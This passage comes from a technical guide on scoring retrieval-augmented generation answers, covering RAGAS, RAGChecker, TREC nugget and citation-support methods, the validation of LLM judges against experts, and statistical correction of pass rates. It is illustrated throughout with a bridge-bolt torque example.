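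$$\text{Answer relevance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q,q_i).$$

For the bolt answer, the model would write something like "How do you fit and tighten new bolts?" If three such questions had similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the score would be 0.90. Es and colleagues chose to exclude factual accuracy from this measure, so correcting the torque would not change the score. They did want it to penalise incomplete answers, and it matched human judgements 78 per cent of the time when one of two answers was deliberately incomplete. But a model given only the bolt answer cannot detect that the manual requires jacks.

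For the search, the original paper measured context relevance, the share of retrieved sentences that the model considers necessary for answering the question. Later versions of RAGAS use context precision and context recall, which Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, reimplemented for the programming language R. Context recall splits the reference answer into statements and gives the share that the retrieved text supports. Context precision measures how near the top the useful chunks rank. If $v_k$ is 1 when the chunk at rank $k$ is useful and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of useful chunks among the first $k$, then

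$$\text{Context precision}=\frac{\sum_k v_k P_k}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

Suppose the search returned three chunks in this order: the tightening steps with the torque, a passage on repainting, and the warning about jacks. Together they contain all six points, so context recall is 1. The useful chunks rank first and third, so context precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. It would still be 0.83 if ten more irrelevant chunks followed, because chunks below the last useful one don't enter the formula.

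The perfect context recall does help find the cause of the omission. The retrieved text contained the warning, so if the warning fit in the prompt, the language model left it out.

### Adding the reference answer

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also splits answers into claims, but compares them with the reference answer as well as the retrieved text. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, here 4/5. Recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer supports, here 4/6, because the answer omits the correct torque and the warning. F1 is 0.73. Unlike the keywords that FAE-Score compares, a claim keeps a value together with the thing it describes.

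RAGChecker also classifies each claim that the reference doesn't support by its source. The claim may match a relevant chunk (one that contains at least one of the reference's claims), an irrelevant chunk, or no chunk, in which case it counts as a hallucination. The wrong torque appears in no chunk, so the hallucination score is 1/5.

Suppose the passage on repainting had instead covered larger bolts elsewhere on the bridge, with a torque of 410 N·m. The checker could then find support for "the final torque is 410 N·m", and faithfulness would rise from 0.8 to 1, although the answer would be the same and just as dangerous. Precision would stay at 0.8, and RAGChecker would attribute the error to an irrelevant chunk.

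Ru and colleagues found such a gap between faithfulness and precision in all eight systems they tested, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The most faithful system, which used Llama 3 70B, scored 95.9 per cent for faithfulness but only 60.6 per cent for precision. About 36 per cent of its claims matched the retrieved text but not the reference, and nearly nine tenths of those came from relevant chunks. Not all of them were false, since a true detail that the reference omits also lowers precision.

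Faithfulness can also rise because there is more text to match. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of chunks from 5 to 20, faithfulness rose from 88.1 to 92.2 per cent, while F1 rose only from 51.7 to 53.4. They attribute the rise in faithfulness to the extra information available to the model, but it may also have happened because a claim is more likely to match something in twenty chunks than in five.

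The RAGChecker paper tested the scores against the judgments of two annotators, who compared 280 pairs of answers. The correlation with the annotators' overall preference was 0.62 for RAGChecker, 0.48 for the best RAGAS measure and 0.43 for ROUGE-L, while the correlation between the two annotators was 0.70. This is good evidence that the scores can compare general quality, but the annotators were not asked which answer could hurt someone.

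Buyers should also watch for different scores that share a name. RAGChecker defines context precision as the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant, which is 0.67 in the bolt example. The RAGAS formula gives 0.83 for the same search, so two suppliers could report different figures for identical results.

### Nuggets at TREC

All the scores so far give the warning about jacks the same weight as the instruction to clean the threads. Nugget scoring distinguishes between them. Assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first used it for question answering in 2003. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can find present in or absent from an answer. A good answer must contain the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are welcome but not essential.

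Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method for TREC's 2024 test of RAG systems. The systems answered questions from Bing's search logs using a collection of 113 million web passages. GPT-4o read the relevant passages for each question, built up a list of nuggets of at most 12 words each, marked them vital or okay, and kept the 20 most important. It then compared each answer with the list and labelled every nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. The main score is strict, so partial support earns nothing:

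$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets fully supported by the answer}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}.$$

For the bolts, an engineer might mark three nuggets as vital: the jacks, the new bolts and the torque of 210 N·m. The answer contains only the new bolts, so its strict vital score is 1/3, or 0.33. It would score 0.67 over all six nuggets. The strict rule matters here because an assessor could reasonably call the torque nugget partially supported, since the answer does give a final torque, but half credit for 410 N·m instead of 210 N·m would make no sense to the crew.

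Nugget scores measure only recall. If the answer contained all six nuggets but added that the crew can skip the jacks when the bridge is closed to traffic, it would score 1. An evaluator therefore has to check for harmful additions separately.

In 2024, NIST's assessors scored 45 systems by hand on 56 questions. For 36 of these, they edited a list of nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. Fully automatic scoring ranked the systems much as the assessors did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89 on the questions with edited nuggets and 0.73 on the others. This means it put roughly 94 of every 100 pairs of systems in the same order as the assessors on the first set of questions, and roughly 86 on the second.

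Agreement was much weaker on single questions. With edited nuggets, the average correlation within a question was 0.49, or agreement on about 75 pairs in 100. It rose to 0.66 when people prepared the nuggets and the model only assigned them to answers. Pradeep and colleagues consider the fully automatic method inadequate for examining individual answers in detail, which a search for critical errors requires.

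GPT-4o was also somewhat stricter than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, it labelled 27 per cent of cases "supported", compared with 36 per cent for the assessors. Most of the difference arose because GPT-4o chose partial support almost three times as often. With half credit for partial support, the averages would have been about 37 per cent for GPT-4o and 39 per cent for the assessors.

### The 2025 test

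The 2025 test replaced short questions with requests several sentences long. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), language models and assessors divided each request into subtopics and linked every nugget to one of them. Four models drafted the nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged the lists and assigned the nuggets to answers. Besides the strict vital score, the team reported subtopic coverage, the share of subtopics for which the answer fully supported at least one nugget.

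Coverage is a lenient measure. In the bolt example, a subtopic called "tightening" would count as covered because the answer gives the cross pattern, even though it gives the wrong torque. The best of the 20 systems that assessors scored entirely by hand covered 70 per cent of the subtopics but fully supported only 39 per cent of the vital nuggets.

The strict vital score agreed most with manual scoring when people edited the nuggets and a model only assigned them, and least when models did everything from choosing the relevant documents to assigning the nuggets. Each automated step can change which facts count as vital, so errors accumulate before anyone scores an answer. A bridge authority should therefore have engineers write the vital nuggets, even if a model does the rest.

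This time, using the same edited nuggets as the assessors, GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems a higher strict vital score than they did, averaging 0.34 against 0.25. The reason for the change from 2024 is unclear because the models, prompts and questions were all different. An evaluator therefore can't assume that automatic scores will be lower than human ones, or adjust them with a correction measured in someone else's test.

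### Whether the citation backs the sentence

A user who wants to check the torque will open the cited passage. Support scoring measures whether that passage backs the sentence that cites it. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, gave full support a value of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. They then calculated two averages:

$$\text{Weighted precision}=\frac{\text{sum of support values}}{\text{number of citations}},\qquad \text{Weighted recall}=\frac{\text{sum of support values}}{\text{number of sentences}}.$$

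These formulas assume at most one scored citation per sentence. The 2024 and 2025 tests both scored only the first citation in each sentence, to save assessors' time.

Suppose both sentences of the bolt answer cite the chunk with the tightening steps. The passage fully supports the sentence about new bolts and clean threads, which scores 1. It only partly supports the other sentence, which scores 0.5, because it supports the cross pattern and the two stages but not the torque. Recall and precision are therefore both 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the system had not cited anything for the torque sentence, recall would fall to 0.5 but precision would rise to 1. A supplier who reported only precision could therefore hide that the most dangerous sentence in the answer has no citation.

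The scale also has no label for contradiction. The cited passage gives a torque of 210 N·m, which contradicts the sentence, yet the sentence gets the same half credit it would get if the passage didn't mention torque. For safety work, evaluators should add a fourth label for contradicted sentences and report it separately.

In 2024, GPT-4o and human assessors gave the same support label to 56 per cent of 6,742 sentences when the assessors worked from scratch. On other questions, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, agreement was 72 per cent. Some of this increase may come from assessors deferring to the model, so it is not evidence that the labels were more accurate. When the assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o was more lenient than they were. It found no support in 18 per cent of cases, while the assessors found none in 35 per cent.

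The assessors were not always right, however. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements without seeing the labels and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. The assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, or had apparently relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o confused related terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported while ignoring its end. The wrong torque in the bolt answer comes at the end of the sentence, as conditions such as "only in dry weather" often do.

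In 2025, a different model, GPT-OSS 120B, again ranked systems much as people did but gave higher scores. That year, an evaluator who judged systems only by citation support or only by completeness could have chosen one that was very poor on the other measure. The system with the best citation support, 0.84 according to the assessors, had the lowest strict vital score of the 20 systems, at 0.06. The system with the highest vital score had a citation support of only 0.36.

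*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for reports based on news in four languages. A nugget counted only if the citations fully supported the sentence containing it. If a sentence had several citations, each had to support the whole sentence by itself. This prevents a system from earning credit for a correct fact whose citation doesn't support it, but it is too strict for answers that combine documents. A correct sentence about the release point, for example, would fail even if it cited both the rule and the legend.

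*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also checked claims against one document at a time, because the model could take only a limited amount of text. When a question needs several passages, the evaluator should give the checker all the cited passages together.

### The bolt answer under every method

The table gives the scores for the bolt answer as written and after correcting the torque to 210 N·m. Both versions omit the jacks. The search results include the passage on repainting but not the one on larger bolts.

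| Measure | Torque of 410 N·m | Torque of 210 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RAGAS answer relevance (assumed similarities) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| RAGAS context precision | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RAGAS context recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAGChecker precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| RAGChecker recall | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All nuggets, strict | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Vital nuggets, strict | 0.33 | 0.67 |
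| Citation support, weighted precision | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A developer who worked only on faithfulness and citations would stop after correcting the torque, because both scores would then be perfect. Only measures based on a list of what the answer should contain would still show a fault, and only the vital score would show that the fault involves something essential.

### How splitting and checking go wrong

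Splitting an answer into claims can remove words that determine whether a claim is true. Suppose the manual gives 210 N·m for dry threads and 160 N·m for oiled ones, and the system answers "Tighten oiled bolts to 210 N·m". If the splitting model shortens this to "the torque is 210 N·m", the checker finds that figure in the manual and approves the claim. Splitting can also drop "before", "unless" or the name of the part. In the variant with the larger bolts, the claim passed because the words identifying the bolts had been removed.

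The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer. If it divides the four correct points in the bolt answer into eight claims and leaves the torque error as one, faithfulness rises from 4/5 to 8/9. Two systems that make the same error can get different scores because one writes sentences that are easier to divide. Evaluators should use the same splitting prompt for all systems and require each claim to include its object, condition, value and unit. An engineer should then check the claims against the original answers for a sample of hazard questions.

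Even when an answer is split well into claims, the check on each claim can miss errors. Rehman and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o-mini judge the same statements, on 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. On faithfulness, the model's judgements matched people's on 90 to 93 per cent of statements, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between −0.01 and 0.30, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 between the two people. The rarity of unsupported statements alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two people judged the same statements.

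The policy brief shows the problem most clearly. The published agreement figures imply that the two people each rejected about 11 of the 175 statements on average, while the model rejected about one, which neither person had rejected. A judge that approved every statement would have agreed with the people slightly more often than the model did. The study also can't show how well the model splits answers into statements, because the people judged the statements the model had produced.

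Answer relevance can reward wordiness because it depends on how well a model can infer the question from the reply alone. If a crew asks for the torque and the system replies "210 N·m", the model has little from which to infer the question. Repeating the question before the figure makes the inference easy and raises the score. Rehman and colleagues point out that RAGAS gives even a correct "I don't know" a relevance of zero because it treats the reply as evasive, and that faithfulness can't be calculated because the reply contains no claims.

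### Matching the method to the question

When the answer is a single value, such as a load limit or the software release that fixes a flaw, comparing the value and unit directly is still better, because splitting "12 tonnes" into claims only adds another chance of error.

Nuggets suit procedures and rules with conditions, because a missing step can be as harmful as a wrong one. The condition should be part of the nugget, as in "support the deck on jacks before loosening any bolt". The evaluator also needs RAGChecker's precision check to catch false or dangerous additions, and someone has to read the claims it flags.

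Scoring an answer that compares several documents requires nuggets from each document and a citation check that considers the sources together. Citation support matters most where staff are supposed to verify the answer before they act, because a wrong citation wastes the time set aside for verification.

Faithfulness is useful once a system is in service and there is no reference answer to compare with. A low score can trigger a warning or a review by an engineer. Staff should still make their usual checks when the score is high, since the answer may come from an outdated report or a passage about the wrong bolts.

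Writing nuggets for the bridge authority's 300 locked hazard questions need not take as long per question as it did at NIST, because the questions already have checked reference answers. An engineer could probably divide an answer into nuggets and mark the vital ones in about three minutes, or 15 hours for all 300. Writing the nuggets from scratch at NIST's rate of two and a half hours per question would take 750 hours.

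For these questions, the authority should pass an answer only if it fully supports every vital nugget and contradicts none. An average score would be too lenient a standard. With three vital nuggets per question, a strict vital score of 0.95 over 300 questions would mean 45 missing or wrong facts in at least 15 answers.

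## Checking automatic judges against experts

An engineer needs about ten hours to mark one system's answers to the bridge authority's 300 hazard questions, at two minutes each, and must start again for every new candidate and every update. An LLM judge is much faster, but the authority needs to know how often the judge's marks differ from an engineer's, and above all how often it passes a dangerous answer. Gao and colleagues call RAGalyst "human-aligned" because its judges' scores correlate well with human ratings. However, no engineer, soldier or security analyst gave those ratings, and the ratings used for the correctness judge measured similarity rather than correctness.

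### How Gao and colleagues tested their judges

RAGalyst has its own judges for correctness and answerability, both GPT-4o-mini with different prompts. It takes its faithfulness and answer relevance scores from RAGAS and does not check them against human judgments.

The correctness judge reads the system's answer and the reference answer, but not the question or the source, and returns a score from 0 to 1. In the original, hand-written prompt, 0.5 means the answer is moderately relevant but contains inaccuracies, 0.7 means it has minor errors or omissions, and 1 means it is completely accurate.

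Gao and colleagues tested this judge on the same 500 sentence pairs as cosine similarity. The pairs come from STS-B, a public collection of news headlines, image captions and forum posts. People had rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5. The team treated one sentence in each pair as the reference and the other as the answer, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.874 with the ratings.

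The team then used DSPy, a toolkit that improves prompts automatically, with another 500 rated pairs as training data. One of its optimisers, COPRO, has a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly and keeps the versions whose scores agree better with the ratings. This raised the correlation to 0.881. MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together, reached 0.887. Adding eight rated pairs to the MIPROv2 prompt gave 0.894, and RAGalyst uses this version. The team chose between the optimisers by their scores on the test pairs, so 0.894 is probably slightly too high.

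The optimisation made the judge better at rating similarity, and its new instructions are to give a "similarity score". In one of the prompt's eight examples, the pair of headlines about rockets, the answer has eight rockets and gets 0.7, although the reference has ten. In another, an answer in which a politician is "all set" to join a party gets 0.8, although the reference has "likely". A judge that follows these examples could well give 0.7 to "20 tonnes" when the reference is "12 tonnes", or 0.8 to an answer that changes "may" to "must".

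Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers commonly validate LLM judges by their correlation with human scores, often from a benchmark made for another task, without asking what those scores measure. Using STS-B, a set of sentence-similarity ratings, to choose a judge for technical answers might favour the wrong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.805 with the human ratings, lower than the 0.857 of GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. Gemini may have taken more marks off for factual differences than the human raters did. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, Gemini would be the better judge of answers about load limits.

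For answerability, the test was 500 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection based on Wikipedia passages in which many questions look answerable but are not. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had a correlation of 0.700 with the correct labels. All the prompt optimisers lowered this, to between 0.632 and 0.670, so the team kept the hand-written prompt. When the labels and the verdicts are both half yes and half no, the correlation $r$ and the share of matching verdicts $a$ are related by

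$$r=2a-1.$$

A correlation of 0.70 would then mean that the judge was right about 85 per cent of the time. An error on about one question in seven is a lot for a filter that selects questions for a safety test.

Gao and colleagues tried two open models, which could also run on a closed network. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.862 for correctness and Qwen3-30B scored 0.851, both close to GPT-4o-mini. For answerability they scored only about 0.60, equivalent to being right 80 per cent of the time under the same assumption.

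### What the standard errors mean

The paper reports a standard error of about 0.05 for each correlation. If that figure is correct, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.894 would run from 0.79 to 1.00. The RAGAS score would lie well inside that interval, which would undermine the comparison.

The standard error comes from a formula by the statisticians Bonett and Wright,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1+r^2/2}{n-3}},$$

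which gives 0.053 for a correlation of 0.894 and 500 pairs. But this is the standard error of the correlation after Fisher's transformation,

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

and not of $r$ itself. The formula gives a larger error as $r$ approaches 1, whereas the uncertainty in $r$ should shrink. To get an interval for $r$, one has to calculate $z$, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert the two ends back. For 0.894, $z$ is 1.44 and the ends are 1.34 and 1.55, which correspond to correlations of 0.87 and 0.91.

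| Judge | Correlation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, figure in the paper's table | 0.836 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| RAGAS, figure in the paper's text | 0.843 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
| RAGalyst, hand-written prompt | 0.874 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| RAGalyst, optimised prompt | 0.894 | 0.87 to 0.91 |

The correction strengthens Gao and colleagues' result. On the correlation scale, the standard errors are at most about a quarter of the printed size, and the optimised judge's scores clearly correlate more strongly with the STS-B ratings than RAGAS scores do, whichever RAGAS figure is right. The increase from 0.874 to 0.894 after optimisation could still be due to chance. All the judges scored the same 500 pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise, but it would require the individual scores.

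Rank correlation shows only whether a judge puts answers in the same order as the experts, so even a perfect correlation would not make the judge safe to use. If a judge scored every answer ten points too high on a 100-point scale, the correlation would stay the same, but more bad answers would pass.

### How judges compare with specialists

An examination in Poland shows how large this leniency can be. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on a practice case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models with access to statutes and past rulings wrote judgments on the 2025 case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

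| Judgment written by | Total (of 100), committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30), committee | Use of law, GPT-4o | Language (of 10), committee | Language, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. Their marks for language were close, but for use of the law GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30 and the committee gave each zero. The committee found irrelevant provisions and articles that do not exist. Three judgments are too few to measure a correlation, and the committee knew that AI had written them, which may have made it harsher. But bias is unlikely to explain a 28-mark gap when the errors included citations of non-existent law.

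Judges did much better in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Each criterion covers a single point that an answer either meets or does not, and contains all the information needed to decide. On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three candidate judges graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every criterion. Agreement between the two experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. The judges' average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

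GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. But a kappa of 0.6 leaves many disagreements, even between experts. The criteria also have different weights, from minor extras to points an answer fails without, but Akyürek and colleagues pooled them all when they calculated agreement. A judge could match the experts overall and still do worse than they do on the most important points.

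In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 as a judge to evaluate CyberPal 2.0, a family of models for security teams. Thirty cybersecurity experts wrote 115 open-ended questions, and o3 chose the better of two answers to a question. It agreed with the experts in 80 per cent of cases on its own and in over 90 per cent when it also had documents that experts had chosen for the question.

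This is encouraging for vulnerability questions, where the judge can read the CVE record. But the paper does not report how many comparisons the percentages are based on, and choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether an answer is safe. If both answers name a software release that leaves the flaw unpatched, an expert and a judge can still agree on which is better written. The documents also have to be current, or the judge could approve the old 20-tonne limit.

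The most direct comparison of RAG metrics is *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026), from the telecoms company Orange. Brabant used metrics from four software libraries (RAGAS, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) to score one system's answers to 96 questions about internal documents. Two employees with expertise in language technology rated the same answers from 1 to 5, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

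RAGChecker's comparisons with the reference answer, especially its recall, correlated most strongly with the employees' ratings. Faithfulness and hallucination scores, which do not use the reference, correlated only weakly with the ratings. METEOR, an older word-matching metric, did surprisingly well. With 96 questions, these correlations are considerably uncertain. For example, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79.

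RAGChecker's claim recall, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the reference answer, had a suspiciously high correlation of nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers, even though it is calculated without using those answers. A direct count of the gold-passage words that the search found had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly measures how easy a question is. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a metric that measured only easiness would correlate with the ratings, but it would be useless for choosing between systems because it would give them all the same score on the same questions.

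To avoid this, Brabant recommends testing metrics on at least two systems. For each question, the evaluator can then check whether the metric and the experts prefer the same system's answer, so the question's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison.

The rating scale is also unsuitable for safety work. A factually wrong answer got 2 and an irrelevant one got 1, but a wrong load limit is far more dangerous than an irrelevant paragraph about paintwork. A metric that agreed perfectly with these ratings would give the wrong limit the higher score.

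### What the better results have in common

The studies differ in their judges, subjects and tasks, so comparing them can't prove what makes a judge reliable, but smaller decisions probably help. In PRBench, the judge decided whether an answer made one specific point, whereas the judge in the Polish examination had to find the relevant provisions, check them and weigh the errors to choose a mark out of 30 for the use of law in a whole judgment. A similar difference may help explain why, in the TREC tests, GPT-4o was more reliable when it only assigned nuggets that people had prepared than when it prepared the nuggets as well.

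An automatic judge also needs the text that settles the question. The Polish judge had a correct legal analysis, but Karp and colleagues do not list the text of the statutes among its inputs. A judge that has only the analysis can check a judgment's arguments, but not whether the articles cited in the judgment exist.

A stronger model may also help, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The judge in Poland was GPT-4o, which is older than o3 and o4-mini and does not reason at length before answering as they do. But GPT-4.1 doesn't either, and it matched o4-mini in PRBench. An evaluator could separate the effects by having one judge mark the same answers twice, once with a single score and once point by point.

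Judges also have known biases. They tend to favour longer answers, and when they compare two answers, the order can affect their verdict. Levi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders so that verdicts that changed with the order would cancel out. Chehbouni and colleagues describe research in which judges mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance. This could partly explain what went wrong in Poland, where fluent writing may have raised the marks for legal substance. GPT-4o also gave the highest mark to the longest judgment, Claude's, but one case is weak evidence of a length bias.

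A judge may also favour its own answers, but the RAGalyst results show no sign of a strong effect. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and one of the nine models tested, and it had the lowest correctness score in all three domains.

### Expert labels for the real task

The bridge authority should therefore test a judge on the authority's own questions and its own systems' answers. If two candidate systems each answer the 100 development questions, an engineer can mark the 200 answers in about seven hours. The engineer should not see the judge's verdict first, because the TREC assessors agreed with a label more often when they had already seen it. A second engineer should mark some of the same answers, since a judge cannot be expected to agree with engineers more often than they agree with each other.

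The authority can use some of these marks to improve the judge's prompt and the rest to test it. Automatic prompt optimisation makes sense here because it would tune the prompt to match the engineers' verdicts on load limits and torques. Both systems' answers to a question should go into the same part, so that the prompt isn't tuned on one answer and tested on the other.

Evaluators should report agreement on critical errors separately. Suppose the engineer finds critical errors in 10 of 200 answers, with the following results.

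| Engineer's verdict | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| No critical error | 186 | 4 |
| Critical error | 6 | 4 |

The judge agrees with the engineer on 190 of the 200 answers (95 per cent) but misses six of the ten critical errors. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the engineer on 95 per cent. Ten errors are too few to estimate the share missed precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

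If the judge catches only a share $s$ of critical errors and flags none in $n$ answers, the rule of three becomes

$$p\approx\frac{3}{ns}.$$

For 300 answers, the upper bound on the critical error rate is 1 per cent if the judge catches every critical error, 1.25 per cent if it catches 80 per cent, and 2.5 per cent if it catches 40 per cent, as in the example.

### Planting errors

Good systems make few critical errors, so the quickest way to measure how many of them a judge catches is to add some deliberately. A tester takes a correct answer, changes one thing to introduce an error, and gives the judge both versions.

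| Type of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The limit is 12 tonnes | The limit is 20 tonnes |
| Unit | Tighten to 210 newton metres | Tighten to 210 pound-feet (about 285 newton metres) |
| Negation | Lorries over 12 tonnes may not cross | Lorries over 12 tonnes may cross |
| Condition | Support the deck on jacks before loosening any bolt | Support the deck on jacks after loosening the bolts |
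| Mismatched reference | Reference answer: 12 tonnes | Reference answer: 18 tonnes, from another bridge's report |

In the last row, the tester swaps the reference but keeps the system's answer the same. The judge should then fail the answer, even though "12 tonnes" is a plausible limit.

For a pair with a planted error, the judge gets credit only if it passes the original and fails the altered version. Some pairs should instead contain a harmless change, such as "twelve tonnes" for "12 tonnes" or an extra true sentence, to show whether the judge penalises rewording or rewards length. As in the user tests, the planted errors should come from different documents so that they are independent. The tester should count results for each type of error separately, since a judge may catch errors in numbers but miss errors in conditions.

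Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *From Issues to Insights*, ran a simple version of this test. Their RAG system uses developers' issue reports to answer questions about a messaging program, and a small open model, Granite 3.1, judged the answers. They shuffled the reference answers among the ten questions so that none matched its question. The average scores of the five models they tested fell from 0.68–0.90 to 0.03–0.23.

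This shows that the judge used the reference, but a reference about a different topic is easy to spot. The team had rejected BLEU, ROUGE and embedding scores partly because they missed errors such as a file limit of 500 MB instead of 50 MB. The shuffled references do not show whether Granite would detect that kind of error. A reference for the same feature with one digit changed would have been a better test.

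A judge that catches every swapped number in the planted set may still miss a real error, because a real error may run through a whole answer, with an explanation that makes it convincing. When the authority's engineers find a real critical error, the authority should add it to the planted set.

### When the judge changes

When a supplier updates the model behind a judge, a change of a few points in the pass rate could come from the judge instead of the system. The authority should record the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and keep a fixed set of marked answers and planted errors. When any part of the judge changes, the authority should run the old and new judges on this set and look at the answers they disagree on. It should also run the same judge on the set several times, because an engineer should review any verdict about a load limit that changes between runs.

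*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 45 questions for documenting a judge. It includes questions about the model's version and date of access, whether the test set included hard cases, whether the evaluator tested the judge's validity and reliability, and what harm a wrong score could do. It also calls for results to be reported separately instead of averaged together, which would reveal a weakness on conditions or negations.

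A change to the system is another reason to recheck the judge. The judge's error rate depends on the answers it grades, and a new language model may make fewer but more convincing errors.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge with known faults can still be useful if experts mark some of the same answers. ARES, an evaluation framework that Gao and colleagues cite for its statistical confidence bounds, combines the two sets of marks using prediction-powered inference. This method takes the judge's pass rate on a large set of answers and corrects it for the judge's average error, measured on a smaller set that experts also marked.

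Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge passes answer $i$ and 0 if it fails it, and let $y_j$ be the expert's verdict on answer $j$ in the same form. With $N$ answers that only the judge has marked and $n$ others that both have marked, the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j).$$

Suppose the judge passes 90 per cent of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, it wrongly passes 9 and wrongly fails 2. Each wrong pass contributes −1 to the second sum and each wrong fail contributes +1. The correction is therefore (2 − 9)/100, or −0.07, and the corrected pass rate is 83 per cent.

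The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-f)}{n}}.$$

The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. For the differences, it is the average square minus the square of the average, which is 0.11 − 0.0049, or about 0.105. The standard error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1000}+\frac{0.105}{100}}\approx0.034,$$

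and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 76 to 90 per cent. Without the correction, the judge's 1,000 verdicts would have given 88 to 92 per cent, a narrow interval that leaves out the corrected estimate of 83.

The judge adds little precision in this example. If the experts passed 83 of their 100 answers, their marks alone would give a margin of plus or minus 7.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the combined estimate. The judge's 1,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 24 more expert marks would. Even if the judge marked 100,000 answers, the margin would fall only to 6.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 expert marks. With 400 expert marks and the same error rates, the margin would fall to 3.7 points.

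A more accurate judge helps much more. If it wrongly passed only 2 of the 100 answers and wrongly failed 1, the margin would be 3.9 points, and experts would have to mark about 250 answers to get the same margin without it.

The correction works only if the 100 answers are a random sample from the same population as the 1,000. If experts mark only the answers that look doubtful, they will find a higher rate of judge errors and the correction will be too large. Each system also needs its own sample. Suppose the judge passes 90 per cent of system A's answers and 87 per cent of system B's, but overstates A's pass rate by 7 points and B's by 2. The corrected rates are 83 per cent for A and 85 per cent for B, so B ranks above A.

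The method is unreliable for critical errors. If they occur in one answer in 200, a sample of 100 answers will often contain none, and the formula may then estimate both the correction and its uncertainty as zero. It is better for experts to read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose the judge flags 60 of 3,000 answers, and engineers find 5 critical errors among them. They also read 300 of the other 2,940 answers and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1 per cent of the unflagged answers, or about 29, could contain a critical error. The upper bound for the whole system is therefore about 34 critical errors in 3,000 answers, or 1.1 per cent, although the engineers found only 5. Reading 1,500 unflagged answers without finding a critical error would lower the system's upper bound to about 0.4 per cent, but would take 50 hours at two minutes per answer.

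## Testing with missing, outdated or altered documents

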